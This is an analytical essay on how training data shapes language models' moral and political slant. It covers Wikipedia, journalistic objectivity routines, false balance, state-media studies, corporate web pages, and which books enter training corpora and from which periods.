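In these equations, a model inherits the editors' own slant only if both $b$ and $u$ are substantial. If a model learned a great deal from Wikipedia (large $b$) but editors faithfully reproduced the balance of their sources ($u$ close to zero), Wikipedia would pass on the slant of the press, and the editors' age, sex and politics would hardly matter.

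News is a plausible source of the slant because the training data contains so much of it. If news makes up about the same share of OLMo 2's web pages as of the text that Wettig and colleagues selected with the DCLM filter, the model's pretraining corpus contains nearly forty times as many tokens from news as from its separate copy of Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up a far larger share of mid-training than of pretraining, and encyclopedia text may have more influence per token on how a model describes people, so token counts can't rule out either source.

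A researcher could run a partial check with existing data by training a third set of embeddings on newspapers and looking at people whom Wikipedia treats more or less favourably than the press does. If OpenAI's associations for those people are closer to Wikipedia's than to the newspapers', the common-source explanation becomes less convincing. The check would not isolate Wikipedia, because books, blogs or academic writing could still be the source.

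### What would count as a test

A proper test of whether models inherit Wikipedia's slant has to change the articles and leave the rest of the corpus alone. The simplest way to do this is to train two models in the same way, one with Wikipedia and one without. The developer would also have to remove the copies of Wikipedia's articles that appear on many other websites, and decide what text to use instead. If forum posts replace the articles, a difference between the models could come from the posts.

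Researchers could separate Wikipedia's influence from that of newspapers by altering the articles before training. They could take 200 little-known politicians, choose half at random, and make those articles slightly less favourable while keeping the length and facts the same. Because the choice is random, the changes would not systematically follow newspaper coverage. If the trained model then describes the altered half less favourably, the articles caused the difference. The same method works for moral questions, using articles on farming practices, for example. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since two models can differ by chance. They would also need to question the models in ordinary language as well as inspect their vectors, and test them again after post-training.

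Comparing Wikipedia's language editions is an easier way to test whether models inherit its slant. According to Johnson and colleagues, each edition's community decides independently how to present a topic, and the range of sources available varies widely between languages. If the German and Polish articles on battery cages differ in emphasis, a researcher can ask a model about cages in both languages and see whether its answers differ in the same way.

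A match could still have a common source, because Polish editors read Polish newspapers and the corpus of a model that learns Polish contains those newspapers too. Models also carry over much of what they learn between languages, so an answer in Polish may depend mainly on English text. The comparison would be more informative on topics where an edition differs from its own country's press. An even better test would use an edition whose articles changed abruptly, perhaps because new editors took over, while the newspapers stayed much the same. Researchers could then train two otherwise identical models on the versions from before and after the change, one on each.

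## What do news reports and company pages treat as settled?

Newspapers supply many of the moral judgements that Wikipedia articles report. Reporters, like Wikipedia's editors, rarely give a moral verdict in their own voice. But they work to a deadline, usually for an employer, so they need quick ways to decide which statements require a source. Company pages rarely report disagreement. News reports and company pages both express many of their values in statements the writer sees no need to defend.

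### Objectivity as a set of routines

In *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese edition of her article, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972) reports that journalists at an American daily newspaper called a report objective if its writer had followed certain procedures. She argues that these procedures protect journalists, who work to tight deadlines, from reprimands by editors and lawsuits by readers. She compares their appeals to objectivity with the garlic that a Mediterranean peasant wears to ward off evil spirits.

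One procedure is to pair conflicting claims. In Tuchman's example, a senator says that the United States is falling behind the Soviet Union in developing a missile. A reporter can't check this before the paper goes to print, but she can confirm that the senator said it, and journalists treat "the senator said so" as a fact even if he was wrong. To avoid accusations that the paper favours the senator's party, she also asks the secretary of defense, who belongs to the other party and denies the claim. The report then includes both claims, but readers still don't know which country is ahead.

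Journalists also add supporting evidence. One editor accepted the description of a dead man as an "exceptional musician" because the report mentioned that he had played with the bandleader John Philip Sousa.

The most important procedure for moral language is quotation. Tuchman followed a reporter covering a delegation to a federal prosecutor about the killing of Black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Afterwards the reporter questioned a priest until the priest called the prosecutor's behaviour rude. The reporter told Tuchman that the interview was a way to print this judgement without making it. Readers would have attributed the judgement to the priest alone, and a model trained on the story would have no more information than they did.

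Reporters put the most important facts first, and editors move opinion to its own page or label it "news analysis". Both practices depend on a professional judgement that journalists found hard to explain. When Tuchman asked one editor how news differs from news analysis, the editor talked for ten minutes without answering directly, then said that analysis, unlike news, contains value judgements.

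The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *Is Objective News Possible?*, gives a better reason than self-protection for leaving moral verdicts out of news reports. She argues that an objective report contains only statements its writer has verified with evidence anyone should accept. People disagree about how to verify value statements, or whether anyone can, and she thinks this doubt is reason enough to omit them. Her argument allows that some moral claims may be true and even provable. Reporters seldom write "this is wrong", but their reports don't give Figdor's reason for the omission, so a model trained on them could as easily learn that moral questions have no answers.

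### What reporters don't attribute

Reporters can't apply these procedures to every statement. Tuchman quotes a parody in which a reporter who doubts everything writes of a man's "alleged" wife and "supposed" home. Journalists don't ask for evidence of what they think everyone knows. A city editor told her that everyone said Senator Eugene McCarthy appealed to intellectuals, and that articles repeated the claim although nobody had documented it.

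Editors may cut a claim because it contradicts common sense, even if it is true. During the 1968 New Hampshire primary, an editor cut a writer's statement that President Lyndon Johnson was getting scared. The editor thought it absurd that a president who controlled his party would fear a little-known senator. Johnson withdrew from the race on 31 March.

In his 1986 book on the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided public questions by how journalists treat them. The press critic Jay Rosen, in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), describes the scheme as a small circle inside a larger one. The small circle is the sphere of consensus, the ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, and everything outside the larger circle is the sphere of deviance. The last column below applies the scheme to an invented report on a new hen unit.

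| Sphere | What reporters do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Assume the view, without attribution | People may keep hens for eggs |
| Legitimate controversy | Quote both sides and give no verdict | The county should refuse permission for cages |
| Deviance | Leave the view out, or treat its supporters as odd or dangerous | Nobody may own a hen |

Hallin's own case, the Vietnam War, shows how the same routines can produce very different coverage. In the war's early years, officials in Washington largely agreed that the United States should fight. According to a Los Angeles Times review of Hallin's book, *The Uncensored War*, most journalists thought that challenging the nation's leaders would involve a value judgement and so wouldn't be objective. Tom Wicker, who covered the White House for the New York Times, recalled, "We had not yet been taught to question the President." Because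 officials disagreed so little, a reporter who quoted them accurately was in effect advocating the war.

On Hallin's account, the press began to question Vietnam policy only when the government itself seemed indecisive. By 1968 Eugene McCarthy was running for president against the war, so reporters' habit of quoting leading politicians now produced balanced coverage.

Some moral arguments rarely appeared in either period. Stalemate became a prominent theme in reports from Vietnam in 1967, but it concerns whether a country can win, not whether it is right to fight. In *A 50-year Retrospective*, Isaacs cites the army's official history, which shows that reporters and military authorities often argued, but hardly ever about the rights or wrongs of American policy. Hallin's findings contradict the popular belief, discussed in his interview *The Media and War*, that hostile coverage destroyed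 the country's will to win.

News reports could treat people who protested against the war in the streets as deviant while treating politicians who opposed it as respectable. Tuchman describes a reporter who sympathised with an anti-draft rally and knew that his editors didn't. He put the speakers' phrases, including "New Left", in quotation marks. His editors could take the marks as a sign of doubt about the movement, and he could still print statements he agreed with. He reported that the rally was almost free of violence, while an afternoon newspaper opened its report with a violent incident. Both newspapers would have called their coverage objective.

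Hallin's scheme explains less if the coverage is the only evidence for where an issue belongs, because then no case can contradict it. Testing it requires a separate measure of agreement, such as votes in Congress or opinion polls. The scheme also has no rule for whose consensus counts. In coverage of the Vietnam War, it was mostly the consensus of officials, whom reporters quoted far more readily than they quoted protesters.

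Figdor argues that editors can choose stories without imposing their own values. She says experienced editors work under constraints such as what their audience cares about, what it already knows and how much space they have. If other skilled editors would make the same choices under the same constraints, she counts those choices as objective. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the audience's values part of the basis for those choices. Two editors with the same readers might both run a story about egg prices and both ignore the claim that no one should own hens. Their agreement would show that they understood their readers, but a model trained on their work would still learn what those readers took for granted.

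A corpus contains news from many years and countries, so the same claim is assumed in one report, disputed in another and missing from a third. It also contains text from people whom reporters seldom quote. Rosen argues that newspapers could once define legitimate debate fairly easily because their readers could not reach each other, and that the internet weakened this power. Training on forums and blogs as well as news gives a model material for challenging a newspaper's assumptions, although a question worded in a reporter's style may not elicit it.

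### Balance about facts and balance about values

When one side has nearly all the evidence, a report that gives both sides equal space creates false balance, because readers will conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented this in a 2004 study of the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 articles on global warming that these newspapers published between 1988 and 2002.

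About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone can explain it. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and a similar share mainly expressed doubt about it. Climate scientists became more certain over those fourteen years, so a balanced article from 1989 is easier to defend than one from 2002. But the reporters' usual method didn't require them to find out how many scientists held each view.

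The practice later declined. Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries, and reported in 2021 that about 90% accurately represented the human contribution to climate change. Some conservative newspapers did worse. Since a corpus made from Common Crawl can include both old and recent articles, a model trained on it may learn either treatment.

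Measurements can settle whether humans warm the climate, but not whether battery cages are wrong. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) distinguish descriptive ethics, which records the values people hold, from normative ethics, which asks what is right. A report that animal charities oppose cages and producers defend them is descriptive. It can be inaccurate, for instance if it implies that the public is evenly split when polls show otherwise, but even an accurate report doesn't settle whether cages are wrong. Vida and colleagues surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that some researchers blurred the distinction by building models from records of people's opinions and then using them to judge new cases.

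Reporters treat some moral questions as closed. American newspapers argued about slavery in the 1850s, but no serious newspaper today would quote a defender of slavery to balance an article about its victims. Reporters stopped looking for the other side because people came to agree that slavery was wrong, not because anyone discovered it by measurement. So even-handed coverage of values always depends on first deciding which values are open to dispute, and reporters usually decide by looking at who still disagrees.

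An assistant that says people disagree about whether caged hens can spread their wings gives false balance on a matter of fact. If it says that people disagree about whether cheap eggs justify the cages, it describes a real moral dispute, though the person asking may have wanted an answer. A test that checks only whether the assistant mentions two sides would score both answers the same. Researchers need separate questions for facts and values, and for values they have to say what standard they are using, because public opinion, moral philosophers' opinion and the strength of the arguments could each give a different result.

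### State media and a direct test of influence

Governments that control newspapers can decide what those newspapers treat as settled. State media is useful for studying whether institutional text can change a model's stance, because the government's position is usually known and other text in the same language offers a comparison. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies on the question, five of them centred on China.

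Researchers searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for Chinese state-coordinated media, which is news that the state scripts or curates. They compared five-word sequences and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. This was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The overall share was small, but it rose as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

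Many of these matches may not come from official websites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrases passing through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like general information. Repetition also helps models memorise phrases. Given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, commercial models produced the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as for phrases from general web text.

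Russian news shows how quotation can spread official text in a similar way. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates how often one outlet uses a quote because another outlet used it first. On average, Russian state-controlled media caused 24.2% of the cases in which other Russian outlets used a quote after they did. The figure for the radio station Echo of Moscow was 24.7%. Even when independent reporters attribute an official's words correctly, they add another copy of those words to the web.

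The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, Meta's open model, on state-coordinated media, then asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had made no difference. Training on state-scripted news also produced more pro-government answers than training on other Chinese text, so the additional Chinese text alone can't explain the result. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

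This is good evidence that a small amount of institutional text can shift a model's stance. But the conditions favoured a large effect. The documents came at the end of training, in concentrated form, and the questions were about the institutions praised in them. Ordinary pretraining would mix the same documents with far more text on the same and other subjects. Llama-2-13b is also old and fairly small by current standards, and the experiment didn't test whether full post-training would have removed the effect.

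The researchers then audited commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know the source of each answer rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The same pattern appeared when language models judged the answers, including answers to questions that real users had asked, and it was stronger in larger models. A final study covered 37 countries in which one language dominates. Answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English where the press was less free. There was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction, where the press was freest.

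Waight and colleagues describe the cross-national result as correlational, and the comparison of languages has the same weakness. In a censored country, personal text is also likely to contain less criticism of the government, so an answer in the local language may reflect cautious forum users as well as newspapers. Developers may also train an assistant differently for different languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a related point about a model's origin, which affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules. These are hard to separate from outside. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a guarded answer from a model made in China could be due to the law, regardless of the text it was trained on.

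### Beyond Chinese

The share of state media in pretraining data varies widely by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the English corpus FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2 for pages from state media, which they defined broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 0.2–0.6% of English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Māori. All of the Māori state-media pages came from independent outlets, while about 60% of the Belarusian ones came from outlets under state control.

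Among English state-media pages, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise, from late 2024, mainly to independent outlets opting out of crawling. The number of pages from those outlets fell several-fold, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed far less. Opting out can therefore make the news in a corpus more one-sided even if nobody adds propaganda.

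The figures depend on how one classifies outlets. Li and colleagues applied 2025 classifications to every year. Their source had changed the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled only that year. With the 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

A news report can take a side in a dispute through its choice of verb. In Li and colleagues' examples, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. Each sentence assumes an answer to who owns the peninsula without arguing for it. In the sample they studied, Russian state-controlled outlets had published 215,984 English-language articles and Ukrainian ones 4,066. Going by state media alone, "rejoined" would therefore seem to be the normal word, but private newspapers, which Li and colleagues left out, may well use "annexed".

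They also tested how consulting state media while answering affects a model's responses, using 720 questions about disputed territories. When models were given state-media articles, their English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than when they were given no documents in 8 of 16 settings, more often in 2, and about equally often in 6. This shows that models can adopt an outlet's assumptions from articles they are given, but the test doesn't measure what they retain from training. The four models tested were from 2024.

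Some developers have deliberately selected official media. *MediaGPT* (2023) describes a Chinese model whose pretraining data included about 250 gigabytes of text from influential Chinese media and from English-language media "with official backgrounds". Its developers chose these sources because professional journalists had produced them, and considered them credible and high-quality. This standard favors careful editing, so it can admit carefully edited state newspapers.

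### Company pages and the corporate tone

Company pages stay almost entirely within Hallin's sphere of consensus, because a company that admitted a serious moral dispute about its product would give customers a reason to leave.

In a 2015 study, *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined the values that large American companies advertise. About 85% of the companies in the S&P 500 stock index had a section of their website on corporate culture. The most common value was innovation, which about 80% mentioned, followed by integrity and respect at about 70%. The advertised values had no evident relation to company performance, but companies performed better where employees considered their managers trustworthy and ethical.

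These values are so widely shared that stating them rules out very little. An egg producer could say it values "integrity" whether or not it keeps hens in cages. Such statements become informative only when two values conflict, for instance when honesty about beak trimming would reduce sales, and company pages seldom discuss such cases. Training on these pages would teach a model which values to praise but give it few examples of anyone choosing between them.

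Some people find a similar tone in AI assistants, which can be polite, positive and inclined to use words such as "respect" and "responsible". Company pages could be the source. Quality filters remove most of them, but still leave more than enough text for a model to learn how companies write. If institutional formats make up 3.7% of OLMo 2's filtered web pages, as they did in the DCLM selection, the model was trained on well over 100 billion tokens of them. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers with 6,400 documents.

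It is harder to explain why a model would use this voice by default, when it was trained on far more blogs, comments and explanatory articles. One explanation is that the assistant answers strangers on behalf of a company, roughly as a customer service page does, and people writing in similar situations tend to write alike. The developer also faces risks like those of Tuchman's newspaper, since a careless answer can bring complaints, bad publicity or a lawsuit. These risks give it reason to reward cautious, agreeable answers during post-training, even if the corpus contained no company pages.

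Assistants' answers also differ from company pages in content. An assistant asked about battery cages will probably mention animal suffering, which is absent from the egg producer's page. Company pages are therefore a more plausible source for the manner of an assistant's answers than for its moral positions.

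## Which books are in the training data, and from which periods?

The news reports and company pages in a web crawl are mostly short and recent. Books are longer, and many that developers can use freely are more than a century old. The moral views a model picks up from books depend on which books its developer could obtain, which has depended in large part on copyright.

### Novels without a publisher

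Researchers from Toronto and MIT assembled BookCorpus around 2014 from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books. They took free English books of more than 20,000 words, almost a billion words in total. Google later trained its BERT model on the collection, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models.

Little was known about BookCorpus's contents until Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined its files for *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. Its creators had reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found at most 7,185 different ones. Many books appeared in several genre folders. The 2,930 books with more than one copy make up 61% of the files, so training on the whole collection repeats those books two to five times, which has much the same effect as deliberately giving them extra weight.

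Romance is the largest genre, with 26% of the files, followed by fantasy with 14%. A separate vampire folder holds 600 books. There is hardly any nonfiction. Smashwords opened in 2008, so the books all went online within about six years.

Bandy and Vincent also looked for a skew in religious content. They had no subject data for the original collection, so they counted subjects in a 2020 replica and in the Smashwords catalogue. The catalogue has about twice as many books on Christianity as on Islam (2,671 to 1,305), but the replica has more on Islam (229 to 154). These labels describe a book's subject, not the author's beliefs. Still, the counts show that taking only the free, longer books from a catalogue can unintentionally reverse the balance between two religions.

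A small number of people wrote much of this text. Among free books in the catalogue, the most prolific tenth of authors wrote 59% of the words. Bandy and Vincent estimate that 3,490 authors contributed to BookCorpus, but they calculated this from 7,815 books instead of the 7,185 they had counted. Using their count gives about 3,200 authors.

Books in a corpus may never have had an editor, although people tend to assume they are its most carefully edited part. BookCorpus is personal text by the definition used here, because its authors published their own work and no publisher checked it. Some may have paid a freelance editor, but the files don't show this. A developer who lists "books" among its training data therefore reveals little about how much of that text an editor saw.

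### Pirated commercial books

Most of the books in Books3 came from publishing houses. The programmer Shawn Presser released the dataset of roughly 200,000 books in 2020, using copies from a pirate site. Alex Reisner, who identified its titles for The Atlantic in 2023, found that most had appeared in the previous twenty years and that about a third were fiction. Penguin Random House and its imprints had published more than 30,000 of the books.

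Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 novels from the bestseller lists of 1950 to 2019 for *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. Books3 contained 59% of those from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 1990s and 2000s. Bestsellers stay in print longer than other novels, so the gap between older and newer books is probably wider among novels that weren't bestsellers.

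### The copyright line

Project Gutenberg offers about 70,000 free e-books, most transcribed by volunteers from books whose US copyright has expired. It is strong in novels and literary classics. Most of its books had a publisher, so they count as edited text, but their editors may have followed older standards, such as those of 1880.

US copyright on a book from the early twentieth century generally lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so books from 1930 entered the public domain at the start of 2026. Willison (2026) gives 1 January 1931 as the current cutoff. Some later books are also in the public domain, because a book published through 1963 lost its protection after 28 years unless someone renewed the copyright, and many owners never did. Finding these books requires checking the renewal records title by title.

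Madhusudan and colleagues report that Gutenberg holds between 3% and 8% of the bestsellers they studied, with the highest share for the 2010s. The high share for the 2010s is hard to reconcile with copyright law, since few publishers release recent bestsellers for free. Some of the matches may be older books with the same titles.

### The dates in one library

The largest recent addition to the free supply is Harvard's *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), which contains 983,004 public-domain volumes and 242 billion tokens. "Institutional" refers to the libraries and other institutions that hold the books, not to who wrote them. In the full collection of scans, language and literature account for 24% of volumes, law for 13%, philosophy, psychology and religion for 12%, and science for 11%. About 44% of the tokens are in English.

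Cargnelutti and colleagues could date 729,604 of the 1,075,899 volumes in the full collection. Adding up their counts by decade gives this distribution:

| Publication date | Volumes | Share of dated volumes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 14,116 | 1.9 |
| 1800–1849 | 106,704 | 14.6 |
| 1850–1899 | 363,764 | 49.9 |
| 1900–1929 | 220,676 | 30.2 |
| 1930 and later | 24,344 | 3.3 |

The median dated volume is from the late 1880s. About 23% appeared before 1860, when slavery was still legal in the American South, and 94% before 1920, when the US constitution first guaranteed women the vote. The released volumes are probably slightly older on average, because the ones Harvard held back may still be in copyright.

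Farmers adopted battery cages for laying hens mainly after 1930. The collection has 39,770 volumes on agriculture, so a model trained on it alone could learn a lot about keeping poultry, but almost nothing about whether battery cages are wrong. It would have to answer that question from older material, such as arguments about cruelty to horses, or from the assumption in farming manuals that hens exist to lay eggs.

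The collection also contains only a third as many volumes from the 1920s as from the 1910s. When Harvard and Google began scanning in 2006, an act of Congress had frozen the public-domain cutoff at the start of 1923. The cutoff has moved forward every January since 2019, but books that entered the public domain after the scanning may still not be digitized. A corpus can therefore reflect copyright law at the time of scanning as well as current law.

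### What an openly licensed corpus leaves out

A developer who wants to avoid lawsuits can combine old books with recent text that anyone may use, such as Wikipedia, government documents and some research papers. Common Corpus and Common Pile are large collections built this way. The books in such a corpus are mostly old, and most of the other text comes from the web.

The gap between the two runs roughly from 1931 to the mid-1990s. Western opinion on race, the position of women and homosexuality changed a great deal in those decades. An openly licensed corpus contains plenty of writing from before and after these changes, but much less of the writing that persuaded people at the time. A model can still learn about those arguments from later summaries, including Wikipedia's, which are usually neutral in tone.

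Old text could make up a substantial part of a corpus. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on pre-1931 English and estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text. For comparison, OLMo 2's whole pretraining mixture is 3.9 trillion tokens.

Token counts overstate how much a model learns from old books, however, because the software that transcribes the scanned pages makes many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Cargnelutti and colleagues also warn that historical books can contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. A developer might remove the worst passages, but a filter for offensive words would miss a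 household manual that assumes the wife does the cooking.

### Books that developers buy

Companies have obtained recent books in other ways. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including those in Books3. It later bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books and scanning purchased copies were both fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement covers past copying and does not license future training.

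The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it gives developers a strong reason to buy and scan books, since a used paperback costs a few dollars. Buying also makes the periods covered depend less on copyright, because second-hand shops are full of books from the 1950s to the 2000s, the years that free collections miss. A wealthy company's model may therefore have been trained on far more mid-century argument than a model that used only open data.

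Outsiders can't easily check which books are in the training data. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that two book collections made up 16% of GPT-3's training mixture, but it didn't identify the books. Meta reported in 2023 that Gutenberg and Books3 supplied 4.5% of the mixture for its first LLaMA models. The leading companies don't appear to publish such figures for their current models. OLMo 2's mixture has no separate collection of novels or other commercial books, but the mixtures for closed models may differ.

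### Models fine-tuned on one decade's bestsellers

Madhusudan and colleagues collected their bestsellers to test whether the period of the books changes what a model writes. They sorted the novels by decade, with 64 to 97 in each, and cut them into segments of about 8,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on each decade's novels separately.

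Each fine-tuned model completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each. GPT-4 then sorted the completions by the gender, sexual orientation, race or religion they mentioned. In a check on 50 cases, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time. The table shows four results for Llama 3, as percentages of completions.

| Decade of the novels | CEO is a woman | Woman's fiancé is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Islam linked to defacing a monument |
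|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8 | 2 | 28 | 22 |
| 1960s | 4 | 0 | 26 | 34 |
| 1970s | 8 | 0 | 28 | 18 |
| 1980s | 4 | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| 1990s | 12 | 6 | 28 | 26 |
| 2000s | 12 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| 2010s | 22 | 12 | 6 | 48 |

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that, in these figures, the rise in female CEOs in the 1990s reflects third-wave feminism and the rise for Islam in the 2000s reflects attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

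With 50 completions per cell, a change from one decade to the next means very little. The rise in female CEOs from the 1980s to the 1990s is a change from two completions to six, which could easily be chance. The whole rise from 8% to 22% is about twice its standard error, so it is more credible but still uncertain. The figure for Islam was already 36% with novels from the 1980s, which makes the explanation based on 2001 doubtful. The broad trends are better evidence, particularly because the other two models showed similar ones.

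The trends also don't all move towards present-day ideals. Black mathematicians became rarer in the completions as the novels became more recent, so training a model on newer books would not automatically teach it fewer stereotypes.

These tests measure a model's presuppositions about who holds a role, not its moral judgements. A model could associate CEOs mostly with men and still answer, when asked, that women should have the same chance. All three models had also been trained on large amounts of modern text and post-trained as assistants before they were trained on any of the bestsellers. The study shows that a fairly small set of novels can shift a model's associations, at least when they come last in training.

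### Models trained only on old text

Fine-tuning on old books doesn't remove what a model has already learned. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, therefore distinguishes models trained from scratch on old text from modern models fine-tuned on it. Researchers have released several from-scratch models of this type since 2025.

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They set the cutoff for the training text at the end of 1930 because of copyright. Some later text got past their filter, and the model has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations.

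In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral judgements from talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned twelve questions from old opinion surveys into sentences for the models to complete. One question, from 1936, was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. The models had to call each situation good, bad or neither and give a reason.

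Twelve answers from each model are weak evidence of its views on moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues chose the items from about 420 candidates, looking for morally and culturally contested situations. They also used only one answer per model for each item, favoring the position the model took most often but requiring an answer short and clear enough for a person to guess.

They needed such answers because 240 participants in the main experiment had to predict what one of the models would say. Those assigned to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those assigned to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. The larger drop is indirect evidence that talkie's answers sounded less moral to present-day readers, but the participants knew what their model had been trained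 on, so some may have based their ratings partly on their expectations.

Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and had different post-training. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with talkie's architecture on the web corpus FineWeb, but they report its scores for knowledge, language and arithmetic, not its moral answers. Even a moral difference between talkie and the twin could come from either the period or the genre of their training text, since talkie learned from books and newspapers and the twin from web pages.

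In post-training, Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers taken from old reference works, including etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. Etiquette manuals consist largely of instructions on how to behave, so a few of these books may have shaped the model's moral manner more than the billions of tokens in its pretraining data. The researchers then used modern Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they say inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period.

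Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such modern influence with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. In post-training, they accepted an answer only if nearly all its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a source passage written before the cutoff. Almost 98% of the model's 54-billion-token corpus comes from Institutional Books, so its answers to moral questions would show fairly directly what a model learns from one university library's books. Luo and colleagues tested the model's general ability and knowledge of historical events, but not its moral views.

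*History LLMs*, by the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, discusses the wider use of such models for research. Their Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Asking all the Ranke models the same moral questions would test the effect of period more cleanly than comparing talkie with a modern assistant, because the Ranke models share a size and a general design.

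A training cutoff doesn't give a model the outlook of its final year. Talkie was trained on texts from many decades, and people writing in 1830 and 1930 would have disagreed about a great deal. Because a model trained on the past might still struggle to speak from one particular point in it, *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would. It also cautions that modeling people's texts may not be the same as modeling their minds.

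### Who gets published

Old books don't represent everyone alive when they were published. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes the characters that talkie produces as mostly well-off and literate. The essay lists a physician, a journalist, a gentleman and a compositor, and notes a surprising emphasis on London. A model trained on such books would learn a farm labourer's view of how to treat animals mainly from people who wrote about labourers.

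Later books have a narrow set of authors too. In a 2020 New York Times analysis of fiction from major publishers, Richard Jean So and Gus Wezerek identified the author's race for 7,124 books published between 1950 and 2018, and 95% were by white authors. The bestsellers that Madhusudan and colleagues used have mostly white, Christian and heterosexual authors, with more men than women, although the gender gap narrows in recent decades.

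Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee found in 2018 that the share of English-language fiction titles written by women fell from about half around 1850 to about a quarter around 1950. A corpus of Victorian novels may therefore contain a larger share of women's writing than a corpus of mid-twentieth-century novels, even though women had fewer legal rights in the Victorian period.

Editors decide which manuscripts become books. A 2019 survey of the American industry by the publisher Lee & Low found that 85% of editorial staff were white and about three quarters of all staff were women. Neither figure measures the editors' moral views, and editors also have to guess what readers will buy. Self-published books skip this selection, but nobody seems to have surveyed BookCorpus authors.

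### How novels carry values

A sermon, a legal treatise or an etiquette manual usually states its norms in the author's own voice. Novelists give opinions to characters, and often to characters they want readers to dislike. They can also write a character's thoughts as though they were the narrator's, as in this invented passage:

> The hens were perfectly comfortable. Anyone could see that. Aldous shut the shed door quickly, so that he would not have to hear them.

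The first sentence is an excuse Aldous tells himself, though on its own it would suit an egg producer's website. The third sentence suggests that he doesn't believe it. A model has to track both the excuse and the doubt to predict such passages well.

Readers often work out what a novel endorses from its plot, such as Aldous losing his farm or his daughter no longer speaking to him. In a model's training data, a villain's speech and its consequences may never appear in the same segment. An 8,000-token segment like those Madhusudan and colleagues used holds about 6,000 words, while the average BookCorpus file has about 89,000, so most segments containing a villain's speech will leave out the ending. The model can still learn from the rest of the corpus, including reviews and school essays, that readers condemn such characters.

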